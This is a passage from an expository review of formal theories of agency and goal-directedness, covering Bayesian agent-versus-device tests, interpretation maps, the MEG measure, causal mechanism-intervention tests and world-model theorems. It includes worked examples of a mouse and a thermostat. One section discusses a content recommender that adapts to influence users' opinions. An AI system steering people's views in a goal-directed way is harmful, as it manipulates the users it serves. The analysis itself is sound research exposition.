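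Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and consider two families of explanation. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes a best action for that goal and sometimes errs. Each device d has a weight w_d and each goal u has a weight w_u, which say how plausible it was before we saw anything. Averaging over each family gives the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs:

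M_d(history) = Σ w_d × d(history)

M_g(history) = Σ w_u × π_u(history)

Here π_u is the policy of a system that pursues u, averaged over all its possible error rates. If the two families are equally plausible at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family has four goals, one for each balloon. A device's move depends only on what is directly ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and on its last move, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. With four possible moves in each context, there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, or about 281 trillion. The device family also allows for errors by averaging over all the ways of dividing probability among the four moves in each context.

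We applied the formulas by hand to an example that is not in the paper. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the single best of the four for reaching the red balloon, and all in the same device context, as when it travels straight across empty floor. For the red goal, we average (1 − ε)¹⁰ over every error rate ε from 0 to 1, which gives 1/11. The red goal has a weight of 1/4, so M_g is at least 1/44. For the devices, the average is 3! × 10!/13! = 6/1716, or 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least (1/44)/(1/44 + 1/286), which is about 0.87.

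If the corridor is instead a staircase, the moves alternate between up and right, and the device family has to learn a separate response for each of two contexts. With five moves in each context, M_d = (1/56)², and the probability of an agent rises to about 0.99. The same goal explains more on the staircase because it covers both kinds of move.

The paper's results follow the same pattern. The numbers below are the negative natural logarithms of the probability each family assigned to each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

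| Path | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

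The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by following simple rules. The result for the change of goal depends on an extra assumption by Orseau and colleagues that agents can occasionally switch goals. Without it, the agent family's score worsens from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device explanation is favored instead.

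The random path shows a weakness in having only two families. The method gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but a model that assigned a probability of a quarter to every move would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either family's score. Both families explain the path poorly, and the 0.92 means only that devices explain it less poorly.

The choice of devices matters even more. A marble that rolled ten cells in a straight line toward the red balloon would also get 0.87 in our example, though few people would call it an agent. It gets this result because the device family contains no compact rule for "keep going the same way". If we add that rule, allow it an unknown error rate as well, and give it half of the family's weight, the marble's probability of being an agent falls to about a third. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence. They call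 the probability subjective and say it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

Whether a system is classed as an agent also depends on how the observer treats computation. Suppose the device family contains every computable rule, with more weight for shorter programs. Some of those programs work out the best actions for a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a planning program to the description. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs to weaken this effect. But their framework doesn't penalise agents for the computation used in planning, so everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest giving goals less weight to compensate.

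Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge". The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and make much the same predictions. Orseau and colleagues don't run the calculation, but it would presumably give each description a probability near one half. That seems fair, and it explains why people have argued about thermostats for so long.

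The method requires the system's inputs and outputs to be known, so someone must decide what counts as part of the thermostat before applying it. It also uses only observations of the system, whereas a causal test would involve changing how actions lead to outcomes and checking whether the behaviour adapts.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

A system's internal workings sometimes reveal an objective that its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls, and two different programs could have produced that action. In one, she wants the money, estimates her chance of winning from the probabilities of the cards, and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, estimates her chance of winning from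 his confidence, and calls if it is below a half.

Reading the program settles whether the system has an objective of its own only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for the chance of winning. That label could be wrong, and the states of a brain have no labels. An interpretation map is an attempt to define when it is justified to interpret a state this way. It assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine, and how the machine works determines whether those assignments are consistent.

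Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, apply this idea to goals as well as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of affairs is hidden. Each action yields a reward and affects what the hidden state will be next, and the decision-maker gets only a sensor reading as a clue. Take a machine with internal states m, which change in response to inputs, and an output that depends on the current state. Let ψ(m) be the probabilities over hidden states that we assign to m as its belief. We can read the machine as solving the problem if it meets two conditions:

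- Whenever an input moves the machine from m to a new state, the belief we assign to the new state is the one that Bayes' rule would produce from ψ(m) and that input.
- The output in every state m is π*(ψ(m)), where π* is the policy that maximises expected reward over time, given the belief.

The worked example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. Under the interpretation, this number is the probability that a hidden state with two possible values has the first value. The machine gives one output when the number is below about 0.119 and the other otherwise, which is the known optimal solution to a decision problem from the 1970s.

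This differs from Dennett's proposal because the interpretation has to be consistent, not improve our predictions. We are assumed to know the machine's physical workings already, so attributing a goal to it doesn't need to help us predict what it does. The beliefs must be consistent, but they need not be true. Biehl and Virgo's conditions don't refer to the machine's actual environment, so a machine can meet them while reasoning perfectly about a world that doesn't exist. The reward is part of the interpretation, not a physical quantity that the machine receives.

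Any machine whose states change deterministically has at least one consistent interpretation. In it, the hidden state is an invented, exact copy of the machine's own state, and the machine is always certain of it. The reward is 1 for whatever output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. The beliefs update correctly and every output is optimal, so both conditions hold. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's second absurd pair in a new setting. We therefore learn little from the fact that a machine has a consistent interpretation. It is more informative to ask whether it has one in which the hidden states describe something outside the machine and the reward is more than a copy of its behaviour.

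*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from an outcome instead of a reward. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but their proof covered only some regulators. Researchers in artificial life later built many machines that do their jobs with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers all of them, but their conclusion is that we can *interpret* every good regulator as having a model.

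They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines and choose a "good set" G, which contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the pair never leaves once it has entered. This set gives each agent state x a belief, and G gives it a norm:

ψ(x) = the environment states y for which (x, y) is in R

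φ(x) = the environment states y for which (x, y) is in G

The beliefs here are lists of possibilities without probabilities. By the theorem, the agent is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs update consistently, at least one state has a non-empty belief, and every belief implies that the goal is met, so ψ(x) always lies within φ(x).

In our own example, a room loses one degree per step when the heating is off and gains one when it is on. The thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees or below, switches it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The good set is any temperature from 19 to 21. If the thermostat and room start with the heating on at 19, they go to on at 20, off at 21, off at 20, and back to on at 19. These four combinations form R. The theorem assigns the "on" state the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and the "off" state the belief that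 it is at 20 or 21.

When the heating is on and the sensor shows neither extreme, a perfect reasoner could deduce that the room is at exactly 20 degrees, but the thermostat's state represents only "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow this because their agents may forget information as long as they never rule out the truth. If somebody opens a window and the room stays at 19 with the heating on, the thermostat receives a reading that is impossible under its model, and the consistency condition no longer constrains its beliefs.

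The theorem applies to a doorstop too. A doorstop has one state, so it has one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and see no reason to take it seriously. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They don't offer a way to measure how trivial a model is, although much of what people mean by "agent" seems to depend on how trivial the model is.

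In this framework, whoever applies the theorem chooses the goal, G, and any larger set that contains R would also pass. If we put every combination in G, every system is a good regulator, just as every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that G may represent a designer's specification or a biologist's guess about an organism's evolutionary history, and that another observer could attribute other norms and beliefs to the same system.

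*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interpret a system using only behaviour that an outsider can observe. In the first, McGregor, timorl and Virgo attribute states with both belief-like and desire-like features to random processes that have inputs and outputs, and show how these states can update in a Bayesian way. This doesn't require knowing how a system works, but it excludes the kind of evidence that distinguished the two versions of Alice.

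### How far does a goal beat chance?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction and treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It scores a system by how much better we can predict its decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

To do this, they need to know what a system with a given goal would do, including one that isn't very good at pursuing it. Their answer comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which says to assume as little as possible beyond what we know. For each level of expected utility that a system could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies range from perfect pursuit of the goal, through random behaviour, to perfect avoidance. The maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π with respect to a utility function U is

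MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here q ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U, D is a decision, Pa_D is whatever the decision responds to, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well q predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess does. E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right, at random, and a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting q does the same, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two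 options.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change if we rescale the utility function, and that it is zero for random behaviour and for any outcome the system's decisions can't affect. The last property improves on loose talk of goals, because a system can't be goal-directed toward tomorrow's weather if nothing it does affects the weather.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such cases could be given a negative score, but they leave out the minus sign for simplicity. The score therefore measures how unlikely the system's results are to be an accident, and someone still has to decide whether those results are a success or a failure.

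Comparing with chance also changes the result for the thermostat. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and warm enough the other half, and the thermostat always makes the choice that keeps it comfortable. This has the same structure as the mouse that always finds the cheese, so the thermostat also gets the maximum score of 0.69. Orseau and colleagues' method compares predictions based on the thermostat's goal with a two-line rule that predicts equally well, while MEG compares them with a coin toss, which predicts much worse. The coin toss makes the score easy to define, but it is a weak baseline for capturing Dennett's idea, which compares treating something as an agent with treating it as a mechanism.

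When the goal is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tested this version and the known-goal version in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where a system has to reach a goal square without the wind pushing it over a cliff. As they made the behaviour more random, both scores fell toward zero. They then scored optimal policies as they enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the known goal, the true reward, fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four, since more policies do well when the target is large. The score for an unknown goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if those squares were its only goal.

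So the goal with the highest score can be narrower than the one the system was built to pursue. Similarly, another of their theorems shows that if a decision affects next week only through tomorrow, the system must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow as toward next week. That makes evidence of goals easier to find, because we don't have to wait for distant results, but we can't use the score to tell an end from a means.

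The result depends heavily on which outcomes we measure. If the class of utility functions is broad enough, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on the text it outputs. The score may also be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable that the system really pursues. They recommend reading the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide, so a low score need not mean that the system has no goals.

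### Whose goal is it?

Suppose a householder sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, but a faulty sensor makes it hold the room at 23. Someone watching the room would say the thermostat aims at 23 degrees, while the householder and the manufacturer would say it is supposed to aim at 20. The thermostat itself has no stake in either temperature. The goal an observer attributes to a system can therefore differ from the goal its designer intended, and both can differ from a goal the system itself sustains.

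Orseau and colleagues' probability and the MEG score both concern the observer's goal. If 20 and 23 degrees were both candidates, both methods would favour 23. If someone specifies the designer's goal, the methods can test it, and here they would show that the thermostat isn't meeting it. But neither can reveal from behaviour alone that the designer intended 20. For a trained AI system, the difference between the designer's goal and the observer's may not show up during training. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well as long as it happens to coincide with the true one, and suggest that changing the circumstances might separate the two.

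Interpretation maps are based on more evidence, since they take internal states into account, but they don't pick out the designer's goal either. Virgo and colleagues hold that the question of which interpretation is correct either makes no sense or is about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended. To find out that the thermostat was meant to hold 20 degrees, we would have to look at the dial, read the manual or ask someone.

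Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to have a goal that the system itself sustains, and none of these methods detects one. Virgo and colleagues suggest a possible way to do so, by letting the good set consist of all the states in which the system still exists. This would remove much of the observer's freedom to choose a goal. But on its own it would also count the rock as an agent, since the rock goes on existing too, with a model as trivial as the doorstop's. To exclude the rock, we would have to add Barandiaran and colleagues' condition that the system's own activity helps to keep it going, which the thermostat also fails.

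## How can we test whether a system acts for a goal or is merely pushed about?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains what makes something an agent by comparing a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Both get a good result, and the rock can work as well as a purpose-built plug. The firm is an agent because it would probably charge a different price if customers became more sensitive to price and it found out. The rock is not an agent, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would run past it.

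"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. That change may never occur, so we can't apply the definition just by watching a system do its usual job. We have to change how its actions affect the world, or at least know enough about the system to work out what would happen if we did.

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with rules using only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of this method. First, in simple settings there may be too little behaviour to compare. If a system makes one choice between two options, its policy already has a very short description, and mentioning a goal can't make it shorter. Second, someone using the method may mistake an accident for a purpose, as with the rock.

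The first criticism is weaker if a system faces the same choice many times in varied circumstances, because evidence can then accumulate. The second is harder to answer. Their method could mistake a marble that rolled straight toward the red balloon for an agent, even though the marble would roll the same way if we moved the balloon.

### Two ways to interfere

The test uses causal graphs, like the earlier diagram of the heater. These graphs have an arrow from W to V if changing W can change V while we hold every other variable fixed.

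We can interfere with a heater in two ways. We could force it off for one evening, which changes what it does that evening but not how it normally responds to the switch. Or we could rewire it so that switching it on cools the room, which changes how it responds to the switch.

Kenton and colleagues represent both kinds of change in one graph. Ordinary variables, such as the heater's output, are *object-level* variables. Each is paired with a *mechanism* variable that specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. Forcing the heater off is an object-level intervention, and rewiring it is a mechanism intervention.

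They also allow arrows between mechanisms, which causal models usually leave out. Altitude affects air temperature through the same physical law in high and low countries alike, and that law wouldn't change if warm air had different effects. But a firm's rule for setting prices depends on how customers respond to prices. The arrow therefore runs from the customers' mechanism to the firm's, even though customers respond only after the firm sets a price. This is possible because the firm learns about its customers before it chooses a price.

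A mechanism intervention is a fair test only if the system can learn about it. Kenton and colleagues imagine repeating the same situation many times, so that the system can learn from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention applies to every round, and the experimenter measures the behaviour the system settles into. An object-level intervention applies to a single round after the learning has finished, so the system cannot adapt to it.

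### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Its choice to go left or right is the variable D. The floor is icy, so its position, X, matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility, U, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The object-level graph is D → X → U.

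The mouse can get the cheese by ending up on the right when the cheese is there, or on the left when the cheese is there. Its chances are therefore:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If we change q to 0.1, so the cheese is usually on the left, the two chances swap. A mouse that has learned of the change will choose left. Changing the ice has the same effect. If q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides opposite to its choice, so choosing left gives it the best chance of reaching the right-hand square.

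The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the original set-up. It changes sign only when p or q crosses one half. If we had lowered q from 0.9 to only 0.6, going right would still have been better, by 0.55 to 0.45, and the mouse would have had no reason to change. Someone who tried only this experiment might conclude that the mouse was like the rock. A failure to adapt is evidence against agency only if the change made a different choice better.

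Now suppose a strong draught always blows the mouse to the right, so its chance of getting the cheese is q whichever way it chooses. Moving the cheese changes that chance but gives the mouse no reason to choose differently, so the mouse stops adapting. A mouse that leaned toward the smell of cheese by reflex would presumably keep doing so in the draught. This part of the test therefore distinguishes responding to something from responding because of what the response can achieve.

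We can also test whether the mouse values something as an end or only as a means by cutting the links to its effects. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice as well as in the cheese, but this doesn't show that it cares where it stands for its own sake. To find out, we can make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by handing it out at random. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. When we apply the same test to getting the cheese, the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is, because getting it has no further effects in this graph to cut.

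Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms *terminal* if it passes both of these tests. For an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, the conditions are:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after we cut off W's effects on everything else;
- the response disappears if we cut off V's effects on everything else.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's choice is terminal, unlike the arrow from the ice. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness could not distinguish the two.

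### From experiments to a diagram of agents

Two algorithms turn such experiments into a diagram that shows which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which belong to the same agent. Algorithm 1 finds the arrows by taking two variables at a time, varying one while holding all the others fixed, and drawing an arrow if the second changes. It does this for both object-level variables and mechanisms, then applies the two tests above to each arrow between mechanisms to see whether it is terminal.

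Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to label each variable. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, a utility if one leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or indirectly, belong to the same agent. In a graph where X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents and returns the causal graph unchanged.

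The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. The mouse example has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs, and for each pair the experimenter may have to try every combination of values for the other four variables. Kenton and colleagues mention that there are more efficient ways to find causal arrows. In an online discussion of the paper, Kenton also suggested merging variables when there are too many. He expected that merging wouldn't affect whether any agency is detected, though it might affect the exact number of agents. He said he had no results on this.

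Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, gave a different answer in a comment on Kenton's forum post. He thinks the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, so it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. This seems to match how he and his co-authors use the method, since most of their examples are thought experiments about systems whose workings they already know.

We can apply such a thought experiment to a content recommender. One worry is that recommenders push people toward extreme opinions because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and others proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. They argued from a diagram that the recommender would then have no incentive to control how the user's opinions changed.

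Kenton and colleagues ask where the user model came from. Suppose the developers trained it on past clicks. If people had reacted to recommendations differently, the model would have been different, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, so on Kenton and colleagues' account it can be read as influencing them in a goal-directed way. If the developers built the model some other way, this conclusion needn't follow. The original diagram was the same in both cases because it left out the mechanisms.

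### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that the two algorithms recover exactly the right diagram for any system that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The decisions and utilities of each agent form one connected group, with at least one of each, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Every agent chooses the best policy available to it, given what the other agents do, under any mechanism intervention.
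3. If several policies are equally good, the agent always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
5. Mechanism interventions can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way we like.

No real mouse satisfies the second assumption, and the fifth can't be met for most systems outside a computer. Weaker conditions are enough to find a decision. The graph must contain something that the agent is trying to affect and that matters enough to shape its behaviour. There must also be an intervention that changes the agent's best policy and that the agent can respond to. But with only these conditions, the algorithm may also label some things as decisions when they aren't.

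The method relies heavily on the fourth assumption to rule out such mistakes. If predators of a moth population came to notice different colours, the moths' wing colour would change over generations, and only because colour affects survival. The algorithms would therefore label wing colour a decision and survival a utility. We could conclude that the population is an agent, or that the fourth assumption is false for moths. We can't use the theorem to decide between these conclusions, because it assumes that only decisions adapt in this way. The theorem shows that the method is consistent with how game theory describes agents, but we still need an argument for accepting the definition.

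The first assumption fails in cases that matter for AI. In an *assistance game*, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The human makes two decisions based on those preferences, the robot makes two decisions after watching the human, and both have the same utility. Kenton and colleagues believe Algorithm 1 gives the right causal graph here. But terminal arrows run from the shared utility to all four decisions, so Algorithm 2 assigns all four to a single agent.

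They regard this as an error and suggest that a condition about what each agent knows and remembers might separate the two. The error is to be expected, because the method groups decisions by their purpose and ignores bodies. The test is little help in deciding what makes something one individual. A later post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explicitly interprets agency as goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to steer the world in some particular direction.

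The method can also miss an agent. Suppose one agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects both utilities. The first agent can then gain only through how the second responds to its policy. Threats work this way, since carrying one out may gain nothing, but a reputation for carrying them out changes what other people do. Algorithm 2 labels the first agent's choice and utility as chance variables, because no path leads from the choice itself to that utility.

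### Does the thermostat adapt?

If we rewire a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on this definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

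They reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers usually freeze the policy after training. If the effects of its actions then change, the policy still behaves as before, so in general it isn't an agent by itself. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This also makes the thermostat hard to classify. It behaves as if it had a goal because somebody with a goal designed it, so whether it counts as an agent depends on whether we include the designer's work.

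Including the creation process also has a drawback, because the rock can then count as an agent. Suppose a plumber searched a pile of rocks for one that fitted the pipe. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have picked a larger rock, so the rock and the plumber's search together adapt. An identical rock that rolled into the pipe by chance has no such history, but we can't tell the two apart by examining them, and they will behave the same way from now on. Including the creation process is therefore right if we want to know where a design came from, but we should test the object alone if we want to predict what it will do when conditions change.

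Whether a policy has changed also depends on how the policy is defined. If it covers every history of inputs, a mouse that learns where the cheese is has followed one policy all along, "go where the cheese has usually been", and so never adapts. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by defining the decision rule as what the mouse does within a round once its learning has settled, so that learning between rounds counts as a change of rule.

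This test works for the mouse because its life divides into rounds. It is harder to apply to a language model whose weights are frozen but which behaves differently when somebody tells it that circumstances have changed. Kenton and colleagues accept being told as a fair way for a human to learn of a change. The frozen model can adapt if we treat a message to it in the same way, but not if we treat the message as one more input to a fixed rule, and by that argument the human couldn't adapt either.

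### Different variables, different agents

The algorithms take a list of variables as given. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that we care about, know how to measure and intervene on, and can set without thereby fixing another by definition. Many different lists meet these conditions, and the labels depend on which one we use. If the list omits a utility, the algorithms label its direct causes as utilities instead, and if it omits a decision, they label its direct effects as decisions.

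Suppose we leave the cheese out of the graph and keep only the mouse's choice and position. The mouse still changes its choice when we change the ice. With the cheese included, we could stop this response by making the cheese independent of position. Now the graph contains nothing that position affects, so we have no link to cut. The arrow from the ice to the choice becomes terminal, and position becomes a utility. In this graph, the mouse appears to want to be on the right for its own sake.

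Suppose we instead leave the choice out of the model and keep the position and the cheese. The mouse ends up on the right 75% of the time when the cheese is usually on the right, and 25% of the time when the cheese is usually on the left. Its position responds to where the cheese usually is, and this response would stop if position no longer affected whether the mouse got the cheese. The algorithms therefore now label position as a decision.

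| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | Choice | Cheese |
| Choice, position | Choice | Position |
| Position, cheese | Position | Cheese |
| Choice, cheese | Choice | Cheese |
| Position alone | None | None |

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines the thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the graph omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision made for the sake of correct readings. If it omits correctness instead, the blueprint is a decision made for the sake of getting a particular thermometer.

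They argue that these descriptions don't contradict one another, because "the thermometer's mechanism" refers to different things in different graphs. If the graph includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the way a blueprint gets turned into a thermometer. If it doesn't, the mechanism is how likely each kind of thermometer is. This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it also means we can't ask whether the mouse's position is a decision until we have said what else is in the graph.

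The choice of variables doesn't make the results arbitrary. Once we have fixed the list, we can test by experiment whether one mechanism responds to another, and an observer who hoped to find an agent might not find one. In the mouse's case, every graph with two or more of the three variables contains some adaptation, although the labels differ between graphs. But Kenton and colleagues say that the level of detail may affect whether the method discovers agents at all, which conflicts slightly with Kenton's later guess that merging variables wouldn't remove agency.

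### What adapting well requires

Adapting to one change needn't take much knowledge. A mouse that goes wherever it last found cheese would pass the test above without knowing anything about ice. But two theorems show that if a system adapts well to *many* changes, its policy must contain a good deal of information about its surroundings.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that makes a decision after observing some of the variables in its environment. They shift the environment by *local interventions*, which change a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or reversing it. They also allow mixtures, in which each intervention happens with some probability. They tell the system which shift has occurred but don't let it practise in the new conditions.

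The theorem is that if the system's policy is optimal under every such shift, we can work out the environment's causal graph and probabilities from the policy alone, for every variable that affects the utility, including those the system never observes. If the policy is only nearly optimal, the model we get is approximate and may leave out weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall in utility when that shortfall is small.

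The proof relies on finding the point at which the system changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster has to predict rain or no rain and wants only to be right. We announce that a machine will make it rain with probability λ, and that otherwise we will leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the chance is now λ + (1 − λ)r, and a perfect forecaster switches from "no rain" to "rain" when this chance passes one half. If the switch comes at λ = 0.375, then r must be 0.2. If we repeat the procedure while forcing the air pressure to different values, we can use the forecaster's predictions alone to work out how pressure affects rain.

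Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions to see what happens. To keep judging each patient's risk well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The result requires that the best policy depend on the environment, since otherwise one fixed response would always work. It also requires the system to perform well under local interventions on *all* the environment's variables. This is a strong requirement, but Richens and Everitt expect that a system that copes with fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model. The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems because there are finely balanced exceptions, such as when a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average.

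Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision has no effect on the environment variables that determine the utility. That suits diagnosis and forecasting, but it excludes the thermostat and the mouse, whose choice affects its position. They think the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims the result "even under mediation", that is, even when the decision affects the utility through the environment.

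*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The system can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Given the same goal and history so far, its policy always picks the same action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.

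Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Then we can get an estimate P̂ from the policy whose error is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose the mouse can always return to the middle square, and we want to recover its 0.75 chance of moving the way it chose. If the mouse handles goals of depth 101 with δ = 0.1, our error is at most about 0.06. For goals of depth 2 with the same δ, the bound is about 0.65, which is almost useless. We could still recover the probability to within 0.02 from a much less successful system, with δ = 0.9, if its goals had a depth of 10,001.

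To find the probability that the mouse lands on the right when it tries to go right from the middle square, we give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It must try 100 times and succeed either at most r times or more than r times. Each option requires a different first move, so the first move shows which one the mouse is attempting. When r is small, "more than r" is easier. An optimal mouse switches to "at most r" when r reaches 75, the median number of successes, so the probability is about 0.75.

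Nobody would naturally want to land on the right at most 75 times out of 100. A system that handles such goals well is close to one that we could ask for the probability, so the theorem is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. However, the proof needs only about n of these goals, not every goal of depth n. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method for recovering the probabilities on systems trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every system failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate, on average, as the systems learned to handle deeper goals.

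A system whose goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from even an optimal policy for these goals. To act well, the system needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Similarly, the mouse with a single choice can go right without knowing whether its chance of cheese is 0.70 or 0.51.

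Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to policies that make random choices and to environments that the system can only partly observe. For random policies, δ must be below one half, because a system that tossed a coin between the two alternatives above would pick the better one half the time. It would then get at least half the best possible chance of success, while its choices revealed nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

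Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Suppose a room's temperature and its thermometer reading always change together. To plan in that room, a system only needs to predict how its actions will affect the pair. If somebody might interfere with the thermometer, the system also needs to know that the temperature causes the reading, not the reverse. It needs this causal knowledge under the 2024 theorem but not the 2025 one.

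These results improve on Virgo and colleagues' revised good regulator theorem, under which a doorstop has a model of its surroundings. The newer theorems don't imply that a doorstop has a world model, because it can't pursue a range of goals. But Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains the information in the sense that somebody else could extract it. The system may not use it to plan.

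Having a world model is also different from being an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. A policy that handles many deep goals in a fixed environment must encode a model of that environment, even if developers have frozen the policy. If the environment then changes, the policy may keep acting on an outdated model, and by itself it would fail the test for agency. The mouse that goes wherever it last found cheese would pass the test, although it has hardly any model.

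## How can the same thing be an agent in one description and environment in another?

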